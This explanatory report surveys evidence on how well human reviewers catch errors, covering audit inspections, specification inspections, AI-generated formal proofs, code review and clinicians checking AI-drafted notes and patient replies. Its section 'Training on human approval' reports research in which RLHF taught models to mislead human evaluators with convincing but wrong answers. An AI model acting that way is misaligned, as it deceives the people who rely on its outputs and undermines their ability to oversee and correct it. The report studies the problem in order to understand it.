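| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

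The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Smaller firms have generally done worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

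The fall at the Big Four from 2024 to 2025 is very unlikely to be chance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the probability of a random drop of that size at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced most of its board and cut its budget and staff, and audit firms can contest draft findings confidentially before publication. EY instead credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

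The blog calls its explanation speculative, and the firms had been improving for two years before the latest fall. Both explanations may be partly right, but the published figures cannot separate their effects. This is a problem for using inspection results to judge reviewers, because a change in the inspectors can also change the rate.

These figures are hard to read as detection rates for other reasons too. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, so the results do not represent all audits. An audit with one deficiency counts the same as an audit with five, and the figures leave out everything that seniors, managers and partners caught and corrected. The inspectors can also miss deficiencies, and nobody has measured their detection rate here.

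The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong, because a firm can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) go further in *The State of Audit Quality* and argue that audit opinions are far more accurate than the 46% deficiency rate might suggest.

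However, auditors can give accurate opinions without catching errors. Suppose 95 of every 100 companies drew up accounts with no material error before the auditor arrived. An audit firm that approved all 100 without reading them would give the right opinion 95% of the time and catch no errors. High accuracy is good for investors, but it is partly due to the companies' own accountants.

### Errors and frauds in company accounts

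Auditors remove large errors from accounts. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) describes an analysis of nine studies covering more than 1,500 audits. On average, correcting the errors that auditors detected reduced companies' earnings and assets by two to eight times the smallest amount that would count as material.

But audit files record only the errors that auditors found, and Caster and colleagues doubt that these are typical of all the errors in the accounts. They cite five experiments on a standard test in which auditors ask a company's customers to confirm what they owe. The experimenters planted equal numbers of overstated and understated debts, and the test caught more of the overstated ones, presumably because customers complain more readily about a bill that is too high. A researcher with only the audit files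 would wrongly conclude that companies mostly overstate what customers owe them.

Fraud statistics appear to show that external auditors catch little fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners, reported by the people who had investigated them. Tips were the first source of detection in 43% of cases, internal auditors in 15%, management review in 13% and external auditors in no more than 3%.

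The percentages cover only discovered frauds and show who detected each one first, so they don't mean that external auditors miss 97% of frauds. If a colleague of the fraudster reports a fraud in February, an auditor who would have noticed it in March isn't counted. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, so many would have gone through only one annual audit, if the organisation had an external audit at all.

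Most of the frauds were also not the kind that an external audit is designed to find. Only 6% of cases involved falsified financial statements. The median loss across all cases was $104,000, which would be immaterial in the accounts of a large company. The frauds that external auditors found first had a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for those uncovered by a tip.

Fraud also differs from the errors in an AI draft because somebody is trying to hide it. In 39% of the cases the perpetrator had created false paper documents, which a language model does not do to support its invented sources. The fraud figures still support having more than one way to find errors, since people outside the formal review, mostly employees and customers, reported so many of the cases.

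### Partners who sign in their own name

Audit opinions traditionally carried only the firm's name. Since around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, British law has required the partner in charge to sign the opinion personally on the firm's behalf. American firms have had to report the partner's name since 2017, but the partner does not have to sign personally. Supporters hoped that naming partners publicly would make them more careful. Opponents replied that partners were already answerable to their firms, regulators and the courts.

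The British evidence on requiring audit partners to sign their reports is favourable. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), compared audits before and after the requirement took effect. Afterwards, companies' profits contained fewer unexplained accruals, which are accounting entries, often based on estimates, that managers can use to make results look better. Fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors qualified more of their opinions. Audits also became more expensive, which could mean that partners and their teams did more work or charged for the added personal risk.

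The timing makes the result harder to interpret, because auditors had many reasons to be cautious after the financial crisis. Comparing with companies not subject to the new rule can only partly solve this, because the crisis affected some companies and countries more than others.

Results elsewhere are weaker. Allen Blay and colleagues found no clear improvement in audit quality when the Netherlands introduced a personal signature. *What's in a Name?* (2019), by Lauren Cunningham and colleagues, compared audits affected by the US disclosure rule with several control groups and reached a similar conclusion. The US rule is a weaker test of signing because it publishes the partner's name without requiring the partner to sign the opinion. It may also have had less room to improve audits, because American partners already faced inspections and a high risk of lawsuits.

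All three studies rely on indirect signs of quality, such as accruals, and none counts the errors a partner caught. A small improvement in detection might not show up in such data. The studies do make it unlikely that the personal signature has a large effect, at least for partners who were already responsible for the audit. They are weaker evidence about introducing a signature where nobody was answerable before, as in an organisation that publishes AI drafts without naming a reviewer.

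## Inspections of specifications

A specification sets out what a product, usually a piece of software, must do. People approve it before the work begins, whereas an audit partner signs at the end. Programmers then write code to match the specification, testers derive their tests from it, and the customer may judge the finished product by it.

An error in a specification passes into the code and the tests written from it. For example, if the specification for a car's cruise control does not say that braking must switch the system off, the programmers may never write that function, and the testers have no reason to test for it. The finished program then passes every test, because the tests are based on the same faulty specification.

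Software teams look for such errors by inspection. Several people read the document separately, then meet to pool what they have found.

### Experiments with students and professionals

Adam Porter of the University of Maryland, Lawrence Votta of the telecoms equipment maker Lucent Technologies, and colleagues tested how well inspection works, first with 48 graduate students in computer science. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, 1998).

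Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages) and one for a cruise control (31 pages). Each person had up to two hours to read alone, and the team then had up to two hours to meet. The researchers found 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second. All were mistakes people had made while writing or adapting the text, so they are more realistic than planted errors, but the list may be incomplete. If the researchers overlooked the subtlest faults, the true detection rates are lower than the reported ones.

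Each team used one of three reading methods. In some teams, readers had only a list of fault types and used their own judgment. In others, they had a checklist like those common in industry. In the remaining teams, each reader had a different set of specific questions and steps for answering them. One looked for inconsistent data, another for functions that would work incorrectly, and the third for functions that were missing or ambiguous.

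The table shows the average share of the known faults that a team reported, across both documents.

| Reading method | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 25% | 37% |
| General checklist | 16% | 33% |
| Specific questions | 38% | 51% |

Compared with the first two methods combined, specific questions raised the rate from 21% to 38% among professionals and from 35% to 51% among students. Using a checklist was no better than using none, and among professionals it was worse.

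Individual readers found fewer faults than their teams. In one team with specific questions, the three readers found 6, 9 and 18 of the 42 faults in the water-level document, or 14%, 21% and 43%. The team reported 23 faults, or 55%. The readers' totals add up to 33, so they found some of the same faults, the team dropped some at the meeting, or both.

Oddly, the students beat the professionals with every method. One possible reason is that most of each document was in a formal tabular notation, and the students were taking a course in formal methods. The professional figures are also less certain, because they come from only six teams and four inspections per method. Even so, with their best method, the three-person professional teams missed an average of more than 60% of the known faults after reading and discussing the document.

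On average, the meetings did not increase the number of faults reported. Professional teams first noticed 5.0% of the known faults during the meeting, but failed to report another 6.7% that a member had found while reading alone. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reader out of reporting a real fault, or that the reader may forget it or be unable to reconstruct it. They expect larger losses in ordinary work, where the meeting may come a week or two after the reading instead of a day or two.

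A team that keeps every reader's written list would avoid most of these losses, but someone would have to sort out the false alarms. Owhoso and colleagues found something similar among auditors, whose pooled individual findings were often better than those of real teams.

### When specific questions help

One checklist item, for example, was whether the described functions were sufficient to meet the system's objectives. A reader can answer yes to that after a quick look. With the corresponding question set, the reader had to identify every event the system monitors and then look for a sequence of events that would produce no output or several conflicting outputs. It is harder to answer hastily when the reader has to list the events and work through sequences of them first.

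Working through possible sequences of events may be especially useful for finding omissions, because the reader can come across a sequence that the document doesn't cover.

The result seems to conflict with Bamber and Ramsay's experiment, in which auditors who looked for only one type of error did worse. But Bamber and Ramsay only narrowed the task, while Porter and Votta also gave their readers a new way of doing it. The question sets covered only about half the faults the checklist did, yet the teams using them found more in total. This suggests the method of reading matters more than the division of labour, although the experiment did not test the two separately.

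An independent replication, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997), used the original researchers' materials but found no evidence that specific questions improved detection. It did confirm that meetings failed to improve detection. It also describes difficulties in applying the materials in a setting where people had different skills and a different working culture.

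The evidence against relying on meetings is stronger than the evidence for specific questions. Porter and Votta strongly suspected that each workplace would need its own questions. A law firm that wanted to read AI-drafted contracts in this way would have to write questions about contracts and test whether they helped its lawyers find more errors.

### Specifications written by AI

A formal specification describes what a program must do, using a logical language precise enough for a computer to check the program against it. Writing specifications used to require a specialist, but language models now produce them from descriptions in ordinary language. Someone still has to decide whether the specification matches the meaning of the original description.

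*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, a paper from October 2026, gives an example of how hard inspecting a specification can be. The task is to write a program that returns the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such number. One AI-written specification accepted the right answer in every example the researchers had, but it also allowed −1 when a valid position existed.

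Positions start at 0, so for the list 2, 1 the right answer is 1. The paper describes a faulty program that searches backwards and stops before it reaches position 1. For this list it would return −1, which the specification allows. A person who tried the examples would see nothing wrong, because the specification omits the condition that −1 is correct only when no valid position exists.

Better models don't necessarily write more faithful specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement and a program that did not meet it. If a specification is faithful, the program should fail when software checks it against that specification. Stronger models wrote more specifications that the software accepted as valid and that led to failed proofs, but this did not translate directly into more specifications that matched the requirement.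 Many of the checks failed for unrelated reasons.

People also analysed 50 specifications from each of three models, and the researchers compared their judgments with an automated classification based on test cases. For all three models, the automated method left more specifications unclassified than people did. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it left 8 of the 50 in the "other" category, while people left 3. Human judgment therefore still helped, at least in working out what was wrong.

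Specifications written by people are not a perfect standard either. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compares human-written and AI-written specifications on 164 programming problems. In a test of validity using Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, only 50 of the human-written specifications (30.5%) passed. Choosing the best candidate from several AI models gave 59 that passed (36.0%), largely on different problems. The human figure may be low partly because the test was strict, and the AI figure benefits from a choice among models, so neither reliably shows how often a single author writes a valid specification.

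Readers may not be able to tell AI-written specifications from reference ones by impression. In a user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that writes specifications with a language model, people who had learned the notation in relevant courses rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications. The pairs covered 14 functions, each with specifications from five sources that were not identified to the participants. They rated SpecSyn's specifications about as highly as the reference ones, both for helping them understand the program and for capturing what it should do.

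That is good news if the specifications were equally correct, but a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the reader would have noticed a missing condition. None of these four studies measured how many planted errors people caught in formal specifications.

The experiments by Porter, Votta and colleagues are the closest substitute, since their documents were mostly in a formal notation. Teams of three had average detection rates of 16% to 51%. Those rates may be too low for a specification of a few lines, which a person can study for an hour, but similar rates are plausible for one that runs to dozens of pages.

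### What a computer-checked proof leaves to review

A computer-checked proof can show that a program meets its formal specification in every case the specification covers. Software called a proof checker examines each step, so a reviewer can know that the conclusion follows without reading the proof, but still needs to understand what the conclusion means.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem published such proofs for 123 widely available software libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that such work had historically taken experts years. Anthropic's language model, Claude, did it in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

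The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes but cannot try every input. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or the failure of a condition written into the test. The proof checker Rocq then verified the proofs.

The theorem establishes safety only for particular entry points, the places where a test passes data into the library. It also assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory and only one sequence of instructions running at a time. A library for reading images could get every colour wrong and still satisfy the theorem, provided it never crashed and no test checked the colours. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

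Someone who signs off on one of these libraries therefore has to decide whether the absence of crashes is the property that matters, whether the entry points cover the functions their organisation uses, and whether the model resembles the organisation's real machines. They also have to check that they are using the repaired version, because Claude fixed some bugs and the proof doesn't apply to the old code.

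This is still much less work than reading the code. The guarantee has nearly the same form for all 239 test programs, so one careful reading of that form and the model behind it can cover them all. However, a mistake in the form or the model would affect every proof.

Specifications can be easier to inspect in mathematics. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In September 2026 Anthropic described a version that the proof checker Lean had accepted. A separate comparison confirmed that the theorem's formal statement matched the standard one. Any mathematician can read that statement in a minute, though the definitions it uses also have to be right.

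Most software has no one-line statement of what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, but the point holds regardless. Wayne (2026), who teaches the specification language TLA+, adds in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a checker can verify a property only if someone has stated it, and that TLA+ cannot express some properties.

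Errors can also occur in software that the proof assumes to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. The test exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run, which the proof about zlib did not cover.

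A sound proof check catches every violation of the statement but no errors in the statement itself. Those errors are often omissions. A signer who sees "formally verified" may read the statement less carefully, though none of these sources measured that.

For legal briefs, medical notes and policy papers, inspecting a specification helps only with requirements that someone can state precisely, such as that the figures in a cost estimate add up. Nobody has formally defined, for example, what it means for a brief to cite everything it should.

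### What reverted code shows about review

Most code has no proof of correctness, and companies rely on people to review it. A developer proposes a change, a colleague approves it, and the company merges it into its product. If the change causes trouble, someone can undo it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and merged changes per engineer had more than doubled. AI may not account for all of this increase. The paper's main estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%.

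Review did not keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half of all changes. The company increasingly relied on AI reviewers instead.

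*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across public code from 224 organisations. In a typical period, formal human review was 8.1 percentage points less common for AI-assisted changes than for other changes. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes without detectable AI use, so AI authorship cannot explain the whole fall.

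Yet at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes later reverted did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a feature there.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. If reviewers had been stopping many changes that would break the product within days, and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have become more common. But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it, so an undiscovered security hole does not affect the revert rate. He and colleagues point out that the revert rate also does not measure defects, service incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

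The revert rate also cannot show how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed changes contain a serious error, reviewers stop 5 of them, and the company later reverts 2 of the 5 that escape. Now suppose a better AI model halves the errors to 5, but the reviewers stop reading and catch none. Five errors still escape and the company still reverts 2, so the revert rate stays the same even though the detection rate has fallen from 50% to zero.

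Several things could have kept the rate flat at this company. The AI-written changes may have been better than the ones they replaced, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. Human reviewers may also never have caught many of the errors that lead to reverts, in which case fewer human reviews would make little difference. The data cannot separate these explanations, and the company may also have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written.

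The number of failures, which is what affects the company's customers, can also grow while the percentage of changes that fail stays steady. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times as the number of changes increased.

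## Professionals checking drafts written by AI

The most direct evidence on how well professionals check AI drafts comes from medicine. Clinicians use language models to draft replies to patients, consultation notes and summaries of hospital stays, and they have to approve the text before it is sent or enters the patient's record.

These drafts contain enough errors for the checking to matter. *One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. It ran the same 142 consultations through all three, producing 565 notes. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), reported at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied, lowers the share to 24.8%. Missing or wrongly recorded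 allergies and medicines formed the largest group of failures, and two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Under different standards, the audit found at least one failure in 28% to 97% of the notes it sampled.

### Doctors replying to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that most resembles ordinary sign-off. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician handled 18 messages of the kind patients send through a clinic's website, each with an AI-generated draft reply. The physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it to the fictitious patient.

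Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the 18 drafts. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

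In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty AI drafts they checked. For each error, 13 to 15 of them failed to correct it adequately, epocrates reports. Five noticed the problem with the advice about a sick child. Only one of the 20 corrected all four faulty drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (7 to 9 people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 failed to correct each error, so another 4 to 8 must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that takes edits as proof of careful checking would therefore wrongly conclude that some of the physicians who left errors in had checked carefully.

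In a survey after the exercise, 90% of the physicians nevertheless called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. All but one physician had sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

The physicians' favorable opinion of the drafts was understandable, because 14 of the 18 were sound and a misspelt medicine may harm nobody. But a physician who overlooks an error has no reason to think less of the draft, so a hospital that surveys its doctors about an AI tool will mostly hear about the errors they noticed.

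Biro and colleagues suggest that the accurate drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, checking could be less reliable in practice, where a good tool might produce a dangerous draft only once in several hundred messages. They also point to doctors' workload, which makes any technology that promises relief attractive.

The experiment tested only 20 physicians on four errors, and all of them worked from AI drafts. Some might have suspected a stomach virus even if they had written the reply to the child's family from scratch. The results show how often these physicians let errors through, but not how many they missed because of the AI draft.

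Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which is surprising because omissions should be hard to notice. The experiment included only four errors, so a single easier or harder case could have produced or hidden a difference.

### Comparing a summary with its source

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, focused on omissions. Three clinicians reviewed AI-written summaries alongside the source, which was either a consultation transcript or the records of a hospital stay. They highlighted important content missing from the summary, then edited the summary. In the 38 reviews they did without software help, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per document.

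These conditions were favourable because the clinicians knew to look for omissions and had everything they needed to find them. A doctor with 20 documents to sign would need nearly four hours to check them at the same pace.

The 50.4% is uncertain, however, because GPT-5 decided what counted as an omission. When two clinicians independently labelled a sample, their agreement with each other was 0.85 for hospital stays and 0.72 for consultations, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5's agreement with them was slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.66. Some of the omissions counted as missed were probably details the reviewers had read and considered unimportant. Their detection rate for omissions that any doctor would call serious could be higher.

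In another 37 reviews, software marked source sentences that the summary had probably left out. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of the omissions, an increase that could be due to chance. Together, the software's marks and the clinicians' highlights covered 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But in an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the software. The clinicians may have seen the extra omissions and decided not to add the missing information, or the automated check may have been too crude to detect an improvement.

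### Planted errors in clinical texts

Other researchers have planted errors in radiology reports and other clinical texts that did not come from an AI scribe. Their results help show which errors clinicians catch most easily, whoever wrote the text.

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues gave 12 radiologists 100 emergency reports from a Chinese hospital. Half the reports were correct, and the other half contained 64 planted errors. Individual radiologists found between 36% and 94% of the errors. The table shows the average for the four radiologists at each level, calculated from their individual scores.

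| | All 64 errors | 12 omissions | 18 confusions of side or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 81% | 75% | 88% |
| Attending radiologists | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Residents | 45% | 44% | 57% |

The senior radiologists did best on every type of error, even spelling, whereas among auditors the more junior reviewers were better at catching mechanical errors. This may be because the wrong side of the body or a missing "no" looks odd to someone who has read thousands of similar reports, while a miscopied figure in a set of accounts looks like any other figure.

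The radiologists raised a false alarm on between 2% and 8% of the reports, so they found few of these errors by flagging indiscriminately.

Individual radiologists found 42% to 92% of the omissions. The average across all 12 was 62%, close to the 65% for all errors. But many of these omissions could be detected from the rest of the report. For example, a report might describe thickened sinuses in its findings and then conclude that the study was normal, so a careful reader could notice the contradiction without seeing the scan. When an AI scribe leaves out an allergy altogether, there may be nothing in the rest of the note to show that it is missing.

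Shen and colleagues deliberately put many errors in the reports, and they warn that the rates therefore do not predict performance in routine work. The radiologists also knew they were proofreading, and even the fastest took almost two minutes per report. An earlier experiment of this kind produced higher rates. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%.

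Finding a planted error in a diagnosis or treatment requires more medical judgment. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes a test compiled from medical exam questions and real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Each text was either correct or contained one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Two doctors checked 569 of the texts to provide a human baseline for AI models.

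The doctors correctly judged whether a text contained an error 79.6% and 71.6% of the time. These figures count correct texts recognised as correct as well as errors caught, so they aren't detection rates. Someone who called every text in the full test set faulty would have scored 51%.

The share of faulty texts in which a doctor identified the sentence containing the error is more informative. For incorrect diagnoses, the first doctor did so in 69% of texts and the second in 68%. For incorrect next steps in a patient's care, the figures were 60% and 63%. The first doctor had flagged 83% of the texts with an incorrect diagnosis, so in about one in seven texts of this kind, the doctor suspected an error but picked the wrong sentence. In real sign-off, that could mean changing a correct sentence and leaving the error in place.

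The rates in these two experiments are well above the one third that Biro and colleagues found. Many of the planted errors contradicted something else in the text. In the hospital notes, each error had to conflict with at least two other passages. The physicians answering messages had fewer such clues, because an inadequate reply about a sick child can be internally consistent. They had to compare it with the reply they would have given.

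That makes the message experiment the better guide for a lawyer or official who gets a coherent answer from an AI system. It is still only an analogy, because all these reviewers were clinicians.

### Whether AI drafts are harder to check

None of the clinical experiments above can show that AI drafts are harder to check than human ones, because none put the same errors into both kinds of draft and gave them to comparable reviewers. The physicians in the message experiment found about the same share of errors as the journal reviewers who read papers written by people, so people may simply be poor at finding errors in text they didn't write.

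A team led by William Small at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared the two kinds of draft more directly. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* covers 100 hospital admissions, each with one summary by a physician and one by a language model. Ten resident physicians edited the summaries without knowing which was which. According to the abstract, they had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three to edit the summary. On average, they changed 31.5% of an AI summary and 44.8% of a physician's.

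Small and colleagues took the lighter editing as a sign that the AI summaries were better. But according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, senior physicians who then reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. Both findings can be true, because a complete, well-organised summary can still contain more false statements. The residents may have spent their three minutes reorganising the physicians' summaries and found little to reorganise in the AI ones.

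Small attributes the risk to automation bias and warns that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. In this experiment, though, the residents did not know which summaries AI had written. If they checked those summaries less thoroughly, the wording must have reassured them, since they could not have been relying on a label. The result is consistent with fluent wording hiding errors, but it could also mean that the AI drafts had more errors to begin with.

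*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition software often replaces a word with a similar-sounding one that makes no sense in the sentence, which alerts the reader. Doctors who dictated a note also know what they meant to say. By contrast, a language model's errors usually make sense, and the signer may never have formed a view of what the text should contain.

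An invented passage can still be obvious to someone who was there. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians wrote notes from this draft, and all but the least experienced removed the invention.

The same audit found six omissions. When the six physicians wrote the corresponding notes without AI, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers conclude that the items were probably unimportant. If some did matter, having the same physicians review an AI draft would not have reliably restored them.

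Experiments on automation bias show that wrong suggestions can make professionals' judgments much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

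The radiologists could see the mammograms throughout, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong suggestion. But they were rating images, not approving text. An experiment with written drafts found a milder version of the same effect. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which six radiation oncologists answered hypothetical messages from cancer patients. Their replies were more alike when they started from AI drafts. Ben Abacha and colleagues note that the edited replies also resembled the drafts in content, which suggests that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment. About 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

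A greater resemblance is harmless when the draft is right, and may even be useful if doctors would otherwise give inconsistent advice. But sign-off is meant to rely on the doctor's own assessment to check the draft, and a doctor who reads the draft before thinking about the patient's message may no longer have an independent assessment.

### Training on human approval

Developers train many language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they rated highly. Since raters can only reward what looks right to them, the model might learn to produce answers that look right without becoming more accurate.

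*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which people judged whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On a question-answering task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. When the training used a more general reward, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On programming tasks, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The evaluators approved more wrong answers after the training, and in the question-answering task they more often did so with complete confidence.

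The training had made the answers more convincing but not necessarily more correct. The researchers also trained models with a more accurate reward, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding a poor substitute for correctness. A company that can check answers reliably during training should be able to avoid much of it, but checking is hardest for the kinds of documents discussed here, such as legal arguments and summaries of hospital stays.

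Later clinical research has left the link to document review largely open. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Maxim Topaz, whose team counted invented citations in medical papers, argued in a Federal Practitioner interview carried on The Hospitalist's website that AI often covers gaps with "plausible-sounding language", making readers less likely to notice that something is missing or wrong. This is an expert's judgment, and the NYU Langone experiment is consistent with it but does not prove it.

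Hospitals may recreate a weaker form of the problem when they adjust a drafting tool until clinicians accept more of its drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, reports that changes to the tool's instructions raised the share of drafts they used from 12% to 20%. The new drafts may well have been better, but usage would also have risen if they had only looked better.

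### What clinicians do with drafts at work

At work, clinicians seem far less willing to accept AI drafts than the physicians in the message experiment were. Hu and colleagues summarise three trials in working hospital systems, in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second trial, they used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low and that drafts almost always needed editing before being sent.

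Physicians in the experiment sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. They may have taken less care because no patient would read the replies. They may also have felt that they were supposed to use the drafts, while a busy clinician can ignore a draft and type two lines. If clinicians tend to discard the bad drafts, the experiment overstates how many errors reach patients.

But clinicians leave drafts unused for reasons unrelated to errors. In the New York study, the tool drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Clinicians elsewhere complained that drafts had the wrong tone or pushed patients towards an appointment. The message experiment also showed that someone can rewrite part of a draft without correcting its error.

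Reading times don't show whether physicians check drafts carefully either. In one trial that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer replies. In another, reading time did not change. The extra reading time in the first trial could reflect careful checking or simply the extra text on the screen.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. The researchers built a tool to estimate how much editing an AI draft would need to match the physician's actual reply. They found that drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking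 a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, whereas her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

This supports the view that AI drafts need heavy editing, but it does not show that clinicians do it. The researchers have not yet measured how long physicians spend editing. The physician in the example thought of the right question, but the study doesn't show how many physicians would have thought of it after reading a plausible draft about diet.

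Low use protects patients even if nobody checks carefully. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 drafts are dangerously wrong and clinicians use a fifth of all drafts, regardless of quality. They would start from 2 of the dangerous drafts, and if they missed two thirds of the errors, about 1.3 would reach patients. In one of the trials, use rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up, after nurses had joined. At that rate, about 2.4 dangerous drafts would reach patients, even if everyone read as carefully as before. The total could still fall if a better tool produced fewer dangerous drafts.

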